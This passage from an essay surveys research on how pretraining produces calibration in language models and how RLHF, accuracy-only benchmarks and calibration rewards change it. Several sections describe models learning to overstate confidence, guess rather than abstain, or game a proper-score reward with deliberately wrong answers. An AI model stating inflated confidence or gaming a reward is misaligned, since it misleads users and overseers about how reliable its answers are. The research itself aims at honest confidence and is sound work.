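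Interpretationists, by contrast, think a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) cites Daniel Dennett's claim that even thermostats have beliefs. On this view, attributing a belief to a system already makes truth the standard for that belief. If the best explanation of a model's answers is that it believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, that belief is incorrect regardless of how anyone trained the model. The untrained model that has the same parameters by luck would have the same beliefs as the trained one, so normative independence holds.

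Training would still affect which interpretation fits best. Asked to continue a text about Australia's capital, a base model might write "Sydney" if the text is a tourist's blog and "Canberra" if it is an encyclopaedia. We would predict this behaviour badly if we attributed to the model a belief about the capital, and better if we attributed beliefs about what bloggers and encyclopaedists write. Those beliefs may well be true. An assistant that says "Sydney" in every conversation is much easier to interpret as having a false belief about Australia. The weakness of this view is that it attributes beliefs too easily. If a thermostat has beliefs, its "false belief" about the temperature may be just a faulty reading.

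Someone could also hold that usefulness is the only standard for what models produce. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a weaker position in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They set aside whether AI systems can have justified beliefs, and think that what matters for ethics and safety is how these systems affect people and other systems, for example as teachers, journalists or scientists. If usefulness were the only standard, practical ends, rather than the training objective, would decide what was correct. A model's false answer about the number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn would then be a fault only if it could mislead someone or came from a harmful habit.

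This position is easier to accept for models than for people. Kelly's examples, such as the unwanted film ending, count against instrumentalism about people's reasons for belief. If a model has no beliefs, it can't have such reasons, so the examples don't apply to it. But its statements might still have their own standard of correctness. DeVilling thinks we can judge them as claims to knowledge without attributing beliefs to the model. He describes a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, but states them all without qualification. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its wording suggests it knows all 50 answers.

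### What the loss scores

Hofweber and colleagues apply accuracy standards for credences only to models that aim at the truth. Credences that break the rules of probability are defective in such a model, for the reasons Joyce gave, but not necessarily in a base model. If the training text is contradictory enough, a base model's credences in a claim and in its negation could both be above 0.5, by their measure, without any defect.

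The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining is an average of logarithmic scores, and the logarithmic score is strictly proper. Pretraining therefore scores a model's probabilities for accuracy in the same sense that accuracy-first epistemologists score credences, but the propositions it scores are about which token comes next.

Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", the training text continues with "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. One model, the Imitator, gives these two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Another, the Geographer, gives them 0.01 and 0.99. We can apply the logarithmic score to the next token, and then apply it again as if the same numbers were credences about which city is the capital:

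| Model | Average penalty for the next token | Penalty for the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| Geographer | 3.23 | 0.01 |

The Imitator scores much better on the next token but much worse on the capital. We can't use strict propriety to choose between these scores, because it applies equally well to any set of events.

So if the optimisation premise is true, a base model still has a standard of accuracy. A probability of 0.7 that "Sydney" comes next is more accurate when "Sydney" does come next. This may give Hofweber and colleagues a reason to narrow their conclusion. If a state is defective when it wrongly represents "Sydney" as the next token, its standard seems to be truth, at least about text. A base model might then have beliefs about text but not about what the text describes, such as Australia.

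Even this standard is hard to apply once training is over. During pretraining, the text contains an actual next token to compare with the model's prediction. When a model answers a user, the next token is whatever the program draws, so there is no independent fact to check the probability against. We could instead ask how often people would have written "Sydney" in that context, but a user who asks for the capital of Australia probably wants to know which city is the capital. The Imitator's 0.7 is much too high as an answer to that question, but the loss function doesn't supply the standard for that judgment.

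## Why does training on next-token prediction produce calibration?

Pretraining scores a model only on which token comes next, yet the answers base models give to factual questions are often calibrated against the truth. Part of the explanation is that miscalibration raises the loss. Take a set of questions on which a model gives its top answer 70% and is right 60% of the time. If we treat all the other answers as a single alternative, its expected log loss is

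0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3) = 0.696

If it lowered its confidence on these questions to 60%, its expected loss would be

0.6 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.4) = 0.673

The model's loss would fall by 0.023 per question, even though the model had learned nothing new about the questions. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, so we might expect it to make reductions like this one. A model with no such reductions left to make would be calibrated.

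This reasoning has two gaps. Training might not find the reduction in loss that better calibration would bring, and the pretraining loss depends on what people wrote, not on which answers are right.

### Local loss optimality

A strictly proper loss is lowest when a model states the true probabilities, but no real model does this perfectly. According to *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), a model that falls well short of the lowest possible loss needs local loss optimality to be calibrated. This means that no rule that adjusts only its stated probabilities, such as "say 60% instead of 70%", would lower its expected loss.

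If we allow every such rule, then for any strictly proper loss a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if it is locally optimal. This is because, under a strictly proper loss, the best single probability to give a group of claims is the fraction of them that are true. If 70% of the claims given 70% are true, no other number would do better for that group, but if only 60% are true, 60% would do better. Forecaster A is locally optimal despite giving all 100 claims a probability of 0.5, so a locally optimal model need not distinguish true claims from false ones.

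A neural network probably couldn't learn every possible rule, since some would treat 0.7000 very differently from 0.7001. Błasiok and colleagues therefore also prove a version for smooth rules, in which the correction can't change faster than the forecast does. For squared error,

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest possible saving ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

Smooth calibration error, like SmoothECE, is measured without sorting predictions into bins. If no smooth rule for adjusting the predictions could reduce the expected squared loss by more than 0.0001, this error is at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues prove similar bounds for cross-entropy loss, using rules that adjust the logits.

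These theorems state what training has to achieve, but they don't guarantee that it will. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill. Healthy patients' scores on a blood test are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and ill patients' scores from −1 to 3. Everyone who scores above 1 is ill, nobody below −1 is, and half of those in between are. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, minimises the cross-entropy loss but can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. As a result, only half of the patients it gives a 75% chance of being ill are ill, while all of those it gives a 90% chance are. Correcting these probabilities would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't represent the correction.

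A deep network can represent many such corrections with an extra layer or two. A developer who could noticeably improve a network that way would probably have done so already, and training might also find the correction without new layers. Błasiok and colleagues present these reasons informally, but they prove that an idealised form of training gives good calibration if adding a correction hardly increases the penalty for complexity. This idealised training finds the network with the lowest sum of loss and that penalty. It is a conjecture that ordinary training works like this.

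The loss also has to be low on new data. Developers trained an earlier generation of image classifiers until the classifiers fitted small sets of images almost perfectly, but their loss on images they hadn't seen could still have been reduced easily. Many of those classifiers were overconfident. Language models train on far more data, often in a single pass. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that language model developers monitor the loss on new text and stop training before it rises.

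### From tokens to answers

The cross-entropy loss applies to whole texts as well as tokens, because the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this for a simple calibration argument. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.5 to all the texts it rates above some threshold probability, but those texts have a total probability of only 0.4 in the distribution the training text came from. If we scale their probabilities down slightly, and the others up so that everything still adds to 1, the loss falls at a rate equal to the gap of 0.1. The loss can therefore be at a minimum only if the gap is zero.

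This argument compares two totals without using the meaning of the texts. Nakkiran and colleagues instead group answers by meaning. If 35 of 50 sampled answers give Paris, however worded, the model's semantic confidence is 0.7. They then consider adjustments that raise or lower the probability of every wording of the top answer together, by an amount that depends only on the semantic confidence. At 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each wording of the top answer by 6/7 and that of every other reply by 4/3. This lowers the loss by 0.023 per question, regardless of how the model divides probability among the wordings.

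Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment in this family lowers its loss. The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions with answers and any way of grouping the answers. They also prove an approximate version that covers other proper losses as well as log loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues then conjecture that pretraining leaves no gain that the model could easily have learned. They cite a proof of a weaker claim, that minimising the loss over slightly larger networks removes the gains that small networks could represent. But that proof concerns the best network of a given size, which training may not find.

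Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on how the model writes. The model can't reduce its confidence in Paris directly, because it has to choose its first token before it names the city. Suppose it begins with "The" half the time, which leads to Paris in 90% of cases, and with "It" half the time, which leads to Paris in 50%. Its confidence in Paris is then 70%. To lower this to 60% by the adjustment above, the model has to reduce the probability of "The" from 50% to about 45% and raise that of "It" to about 55%. It also has to reduce the chance of Paris after "The" from 90% to about 85%. The model can do this only if it has some information about how likely each opening is to lead to Paris.

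Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model can compute, at every point in its reply, how likely it is to end up giving its top answer, then a small extra circuit can make the whole adjustment one token at a time. They haven't proved that the model would learn this circuit during training.

From these steps, they conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on questions like those in its training text if it could easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone, even if it can't tell which answer is correct. The conjecture simplifies the theorem about circuits, which requires predictions throughout the reply and not just at the start.

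The conjecture covers only the probability of the top answer. Calibrating the whole distribution would require a much larger family of adjustments, which Nakkiran and colleagues think is too large to learn. But the argument can apply separately to different kinds of question. A model that was underconfident on trivia and overconfident on arithmetic could lower its loss by correcting both errors, since it should easily distinguish the two kinds of question. Such errors would then be less likely to cancel out in a test that mixes them.

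### Testing the conjecture

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from several families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used four question sets. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level math problems. The other two were TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA's creators chose factual questions that were hard for earlier OpenAI models.

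The models answered in a word or phrase or in a full sentence. On the mathematical questions, they could also answer with a chain of thought, writing out their reasoning before the answer. Each prompt included five worked examples in the style being tested. For every question, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common answer was right.

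Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, which makes sense if calibration requires a model to predict its own answers rather than the correct ones. Earlier studies found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so this result may not extend to other ways of measuring confidence.

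Chain of thought made the base models' calibration much worse on mathematics, leaving them underconfident, even though they were calibrated on the same questions when they answered immediately. Suppose that 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, while the other 20 make different mistakes and end in many different numbers. The most common answer is right, but the semantic confidence is 0.6. If this happens on nearly every problem, the model is almost always right at a confidence of 0.6. Raising its confidence would lower its loss, but it would have to predict the answer its reasoning will reach before writing any of the reasoning, and a model that could do that would have little need for the reasoning.

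Many of the models with post-training were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This is what we would expect if the cross-entropy loss is responsible for calibration, because supervised fine-tuning keeps that loss and DPO doesn't. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO stage changed the training data as well as the loss.

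In the most direct test of whether the models could predict their own answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question in each of the three styles from Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They then used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged, to train each model to produce the same distribution of final answers straight from the question. In the chain-of-thought style, the model had to skip the reasoning and immediately give the answer it would have reached. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions.

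Where the extra parameters predicted the answers well, the original model was usually well calibrated. Their predictions were worst for chain of thought and for full-sentence answers from the smallest model, and calibration was also poor in those cases. This is good support for the conjecture, especially because the test doesn't use the correct answers. However, the test covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one question set. Much of the pattern also comes from the contrast between chain of thought and direct answers, which could be partly due to some other difference between those styles.

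### Calibration to the text and to the truth

The theorem about semantic calibration concerns the loss on questions paired with correct answers. Pretraining lowers the loss on what people wrote, which may differ from the correct answers.

Take ten questions with two possible answers each. On every question, 60% of the training text gives one answer and 40% gives the other. A model that matches the text gives the more common answer a probability of 0.6 each time, so it is calibrated to the text. Whether it is calibrated to the truth depends on how many of the common answers are right:

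| Common answers that are right | The model's 60% is | Loss on the text at 60% | Loss on the text if confidence matched the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | calibrated | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 3 of 10 | overconfident | 0.673 | 0.865 |
| 9 of 10 | underconfident | 0.673 | 0.984 |

The model's loss is the same in every row, because it doesn't depend on which answers are right. If the common answer is right on only three questions, a confidence of 30% would be calibrated to the truth but would raise the loss on the text to 0.865. Pretraining would therefore push the model back towards 60%.

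The base models were probably calibrated to the truth on trivia and mathematics because most of their uncertainty didn't come from disagreement in the text. Suppose the training text gives only the correct answer to each of 1,000 obscure questions, but a small model hasn't retained enough to identify every answer with certainty. Its best guess matches the text on 600 questions, and it can't distinguish those 600 from the rest. It then minimizes its loss by giving each best guess a probability of 0.6. Because the text is correct, 60% of those guesses are also true, so the model is calibrated to both the text and the truth.

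Calibration to the truth depends on the training text being reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory doesn't predict calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the correct answers there aren't typical of the training text. TruthfulQA wasn't one of their four question sets. Their results therefore support calibration to the truth only on subjects where people mostly write what is true.

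### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

A model trained on error-free text can still state falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If the post isn't in the training text, the model probably can't learn from the rest of the text whether it is true.

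Suppose half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that the training text doesn't mention. A model that matches the distribution of posts has to give about half of its probability to such lunches. The training text doesn't show which of them happened, and vastly more possible lunches didn't happen than did. Nearly all of the model's posts about unmentioned lunches will therefore be false, which means about half of all its posts about lunch will be false.

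Nobody can count the facts missing from the training text, but there is a standard way to estimate their share, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It is the fraction of facts in the sample that appear exactly once. If half of the lunch posts describe a lunch mentioned only once, then about half of future posts will probably describe one that hasn't appeared before. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with high probability,

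rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that false possibilities greatly outnumber true ones and that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This last assumption would fail for statements about the lunches of someone who eats the same thing every day, and a model that learned such habits could make fewer mistakes.

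"Calibrated" here means calibrated to the text, so the statements that the model generates with a given probability must have that same average frequency in ordinary text. Even a model calibrated to the truth can state falsehoods. The model in DeVilling's trivia example was perfectly calibrated, but 15 of the 50 answers it stated were false.

The bound doesn't explain every false statement. A published article usually appears in many lists and bibliographies, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. There is also no statistical reason for it to get arithmetic wrong, since it could learn the rules. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

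Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no mistakes, but it wouldn't match the text. Post-training can make a model match the text less closely, so they think such errors are inevitable only for base models.

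Poor calibration isn't enough to prevent falsehoods, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions but consider only how often a model produces statements that weren't in its training data. They prove that any model that produces such statements, calibrated or not, will with high probability also produce falsehoods. Calibration leads to falsehoods because a calibrated model has to produce new statements if the training data leaves out enough facts. More data can't eliminate falsehoods as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

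In this framework, a "fact" is anything the source of the training text might contain. If a source always named Sydney as Australia's capital and never Canberra, a model that said "Canberra" would be hallucinating. Kalai and Vempala avoid this result by assuming that the source contains only truths. Without that assumption, their bound limits how faithfully a model can reproduce its source, and a statement that departs from the source may still be true.

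### Long outputs

Cao and colleagues measured entropy and found that base models become too uncertain about their own text as it gets longer. During pretraining, a model always continues text that somebody else wrote, but when it generates text it continues its own, so one strange choice can lead to others.

To study how this depends on the amount of training data, Cao and colleagues analysed a simplified model that goes off track whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. The chance of this is the same quantity that Kalai and Vempala use for lunches. How fast it falls with more data depends on how common rare tokens are. If the token ranked i in frequency appears in proportion to 1/i^α, the chance of producing one seen only once is roughly proportional to

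m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the number of tokens in the training data. For encyclopaedia articles and stories, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps. For computer code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent about −0.33, so a tenfold reduction would take roughly a thousand times as much data.

The real models behaved similarly. As they got larger, their error fell with an exponent of about −0.05 for articles and stories and about −0.3 for code. The agreement is encouraging for such a crude model, but Cao and colleagues tested only three kinds of text.

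This miscalibration also means that the loss could be lower. If a model is too uncertain about its own long texts, we could raise the probability of each complete text to a power slightly above 1 and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This would reduce the loss, and Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2020 that the right power would calibrate the model's uncertainty. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, and there are far too many to compute it. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture only that pretraining finds the reductions in loss that are easy to learn, so this miscalibration is consistent with their conjecture.

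People make long outputs more coherent by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning (a form of post-training) and lowering the temperature both reduce the excess uncertainty but make the model worse at predicting human text. They prove that developers could avoid this trade-off, calibrating the model without raising its loss, if they could train other models to predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each possible next token. They don't consider this practical because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text.

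## What happens to calibration when the training objective changes?

A base model's calibration seems to come largely from the cross-entropy loss, so it may not survive training on a different objective. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found early evidence of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They mainly studied base models, but they also ran a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very miscalibrated, which didn't surprise them because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Simply raising the temperature to 2.5 removed most of the miscalibration on several tests.

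OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) included reliability diagrams from before and after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint them and describe the base model as well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites the same report as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves. The questions were multiple-choice with single-letter answers, so a change in how the model worded its answers can't explain the difference in calibration.

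### How a reward changes the probabilities

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, which the base model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. If p is the new probability of the first answer, RLHF, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model, tries to maximise

p − β × [p ln(p/0.6) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.4)]

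The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (0.6/0.4) × e^(1/β)

With any number of answers, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A β of 0.25 multiplies the first answer's odds by e^4, or about 55, and raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.99.

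Suppose the first answer is right on 60% of questions like this one. The base model was calibrated on them, but the new model gives that answer a probability of 0.99, so it is overconfident by 39 percentage points, although it has lost no information. The cross-entropy loss would have penalised this change, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the probability matches how often the answer is right.

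This can happen even when the reward is correct. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model can't tell which of these questions are the exceptions. The first answer then earns 0.2 more on average, because it is right 60% of the time and the other is right 40%. With β at 0.25, its probability p rises to only 0.77. Without a penalty, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest when the model gives the first answer every time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also observes that maximising the average reward can lead a model to put much of its probability on single outputs.

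These are the best possible solutions, and real training may stop well short of them. The effect is also small when the rewards are close together or the penalty is large. If the first answer's advantage were 0.1 instead of 1, its probability would rise only to 0.69.

This may be one reason the evidence is mixed. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found no significant increase in ECE when RLHF followed instruction tuning, even after three passes through the training data. Another possible explanation is that instruction tuning had already harmed the models' calibration, leaving less for RLHF to damage. But in the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, most of the harm came from preference training, not supervised fine-tuning. Researchers used different models, data and measures of confidence, so the finding that post-training harms calibration is common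 but doesn't hold in every case.

Post-training can also make a model's answers depend more on a question's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases, and varying the wording didn't improve its calibration much. The chat model was more sensitive to the wording. If a model nearly always gives one answer to a question but a different answer to a paraphrase, its probabilities for either wording will overstate its certainty about the question itself.

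### Is it overconfidence or a choice of what to say?

Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a quiz contestant has a credence of 0.6 in her best guess and 0.4 in one alternative. If she always gives her best guess, she will get about 60 right. If she matches her credences by giving her best guess 60% of the time and the alternative 40% of the time, she will get about 52 right. We wouldn't call her overconfident for always giving her best guess.

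Someone could defend a model trained on rewards in the same way. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A probability of 0.99 then describes how often the model will choose an answer, and it needn't be a credence that the answer is true. If so, the change from 0.6 to 0.99 isn't an epistemic fault in the model, and people are mistaken if they still read the number as its confidence after training has given it another role.

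*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) provides some evidence for this defence. Tian and colleagues asked several models trained with RLHF to state how confident they were in their answers. The stated numbers were often better calibrated than the models' probabilities for the same answers, although the researchers hadn't trained the models to state confidence. The models evidently still had information about which answers were reliable after post-training, even where their probabilities no longer reflected it.

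However, post-training can also distort the confidence that models state. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that models stated higher confidence after RLHF than before. It also found that reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality, which plausibly explains the increase. A model trained with such a reward model would learn to write "95%" more often, including after wrong answers.

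The defence works much better for answer probabilities than for stated confidence. A user who reads "95%" will take it as a claim about how likely the answer is to be right. A defender could reply that "95%" is also just a selected output, but it is still faulty by the user's standard, whether or not the model has a credence. The contestant does nothing wrong by always giving her best guess, but she would mislead people if she said each time that she was 95% sure.

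In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues tried to correct the reward. They trained a reward model to prefer low stated confidence when the answer was wrong, and also tested a method that adjusts an ordinary reward model's scores during training. Both methods are still RLHF, but they no longer reward high confidence indiscriminately.

### What right-or-wrong marking rewards

Kalai and colleagues think that the way developers test models also encourages guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing therefore never scores worse on average than admitting ignorance, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

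Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, though possibly less than for a response containing a few falsehoods. Special tests for hallucination exist, but a developer who chooses between versions of a model by their main benchmark scores will still tend to choose the one that guesses.

They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

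p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, it can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so it should say "I don't know". The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%.

Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the situation. A student practising for an exam may want a guess, but an engineer asking about a lift's capacity probably doesn't. If the question doesn't mention the penalty, a model that is suitably cautious for one will be too cautious or too bold for the other. When the threshold is explicit, a single model can do well at every threshold.

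Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Testing for this doesn't require the model to state a probability, or researchers to decide which differently worded answers count as the same. But each response gives less information than a stated probability would. A model that answers at a threshold of 75% could be 76% sure or completely sure, so researchers need to test several thresholds to distinguish these cases.

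Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example of ordinary accuracy favouring the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

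The paper also tests a simple way of reducing errors on four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The method reduced the number of wrong answers from every model, but also the number of right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

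The 2026 paper also claims that models trained not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated", meaning poorly calibrated to the training text. A model that says "I don't know" about obscure birthdays could still be perfectly calibrated to the truth, for example if it was 90% confident in each answer it gave and 90% of those answers were right.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can include calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer was, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

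y − (q − y)²

This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest on average when the model states its real chance of being right, p, and the average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If the model states its confidence accurately, an answer that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36, and one that is right 40% of the time gets 0.16. Claiming 90% confidence in the better answer would lower its average reward to 0.27.

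Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were only minus the Brier score, the model would receive −0.24 on average for answers with a calibrated confidence of 60%, but it could receive 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could encourage this.

The logarithmic score causes the same problem even with the reward for correctness. An answer with an honest confidence of 60% would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their approach can work with any bounded proper score, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Strict propriety ensures that the model does best by stating its confidence honestly for a given answer, but it doesn't stop the model from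 choosing an answer whose outcome is easier to predict.

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the base model and using no penalty for moving away from it. They trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from more than one paragraph. For a third of the questions they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs, and for another third they removed both, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested the trained models on HotpotQA and on six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Confidence here is the number the model stated, except in the third row of the table, where a second model estimated it:

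| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a second model trained to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

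The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On the other question sets, the error was about half the base model's but still large. The model had therefore learned something general about when its answers were reliable, but its credences were much less trustworthy on unfamiliar kinds of question.

The base model did very badly on this test, although base models' sampled answers are often well calibrated. Pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can express its uncertainty as a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correctness, lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, so it didn't make calibration worse on every dataset. But a model that always claimed to be certain would get an ECE of 0.37 with 63% accuracy, and 0.46, the ECE on the other sets, with 54% accuracy. The improvement on HotpotQA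 probably came from higher accuracy, not from more sensible confidence.

Damani and colleagues tested whether part of the new method's benefit came from the written analysis of uncertainty. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the calibration reward to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore made much more difference than the analysis.

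The results for mathematics were less impressive. After training on 15,000 problems, the ECE on mathematics was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with the calibration reward. The ECE with the calibration reward fell to 0.08 when the model first learned from 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. But that version's accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

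Even the trained confidences weren't fully coherent. Keeling and Street would call these confidences elicited rather than measured. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its average confidences in them should have added up to at most 1. They added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, but often to more than 1 on unfamiliar question sets.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that, in practice, this kind of training lets the model learn only from confidence values it happens to produce. The model usually writes a group of responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the model always writes "95%", no response in the group will show that "60%" would have earned more.

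*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after training for calibration, models mostly stated one of a few confidence values, and used the same values for right and wrong answers. Its method, CREDO, replaces the written number with one that the training algorithm can adjust directly, as pretraining adjusts token probabilities. The paper reports that CREDO gave better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code than the other methods tested. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written confidence and the same basic reward, but also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

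### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Developers can also correct a model's probabilities after training, without changing its weights. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single positive number T, which developers usually choose by minimising the logarithmic score on questions with known answers. This changes the model's confidence but keeps the logits in the same order, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling often works better than methods that try to prevent overconfidence during training.

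A single temperature can't undo every effect of a reward, though. In the example with two answers, the reward raised the probability of the first from 0.6 to 0.99, and a temperature of about 10.9 would bring it back to 0.6. Suppose that on another question the base model was rightly 90% confident, and the same reward advantage raised this to 99.8%. The same temperature would lower it to 64%, leaving the model badly underconfident.

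A single temperature can correct the probabilities perfectly only if post-training multiplied the log odds by the same factor on every question. In the example, the reward instead added the same amount to the log odds on every question. A temperature of 2.5 worked in 2022, which suggests that post-training had mostly multiplied that model's log odds by a common factor. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't correct.

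Whether correction is worthwhile also depends on how well the probabilities still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36. The confidence stated by the model trained for calibration had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.69. The correctness-trained model's token probabilities were much too high, but they still distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, so rescaling them could have helped considerably.

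On mathematics, the corresponding AUROC was only 0.52, probably because the model reaches an answer during its reasoning. By the time it writes the answer, the reasoning has made those tokens nearly certain, even if the reasoning is wrong. Rescaling could still have reduced the calibration error by lowering the model's confidence in everything, but the result would have been like Forecaster A's 0.5 for every claim.

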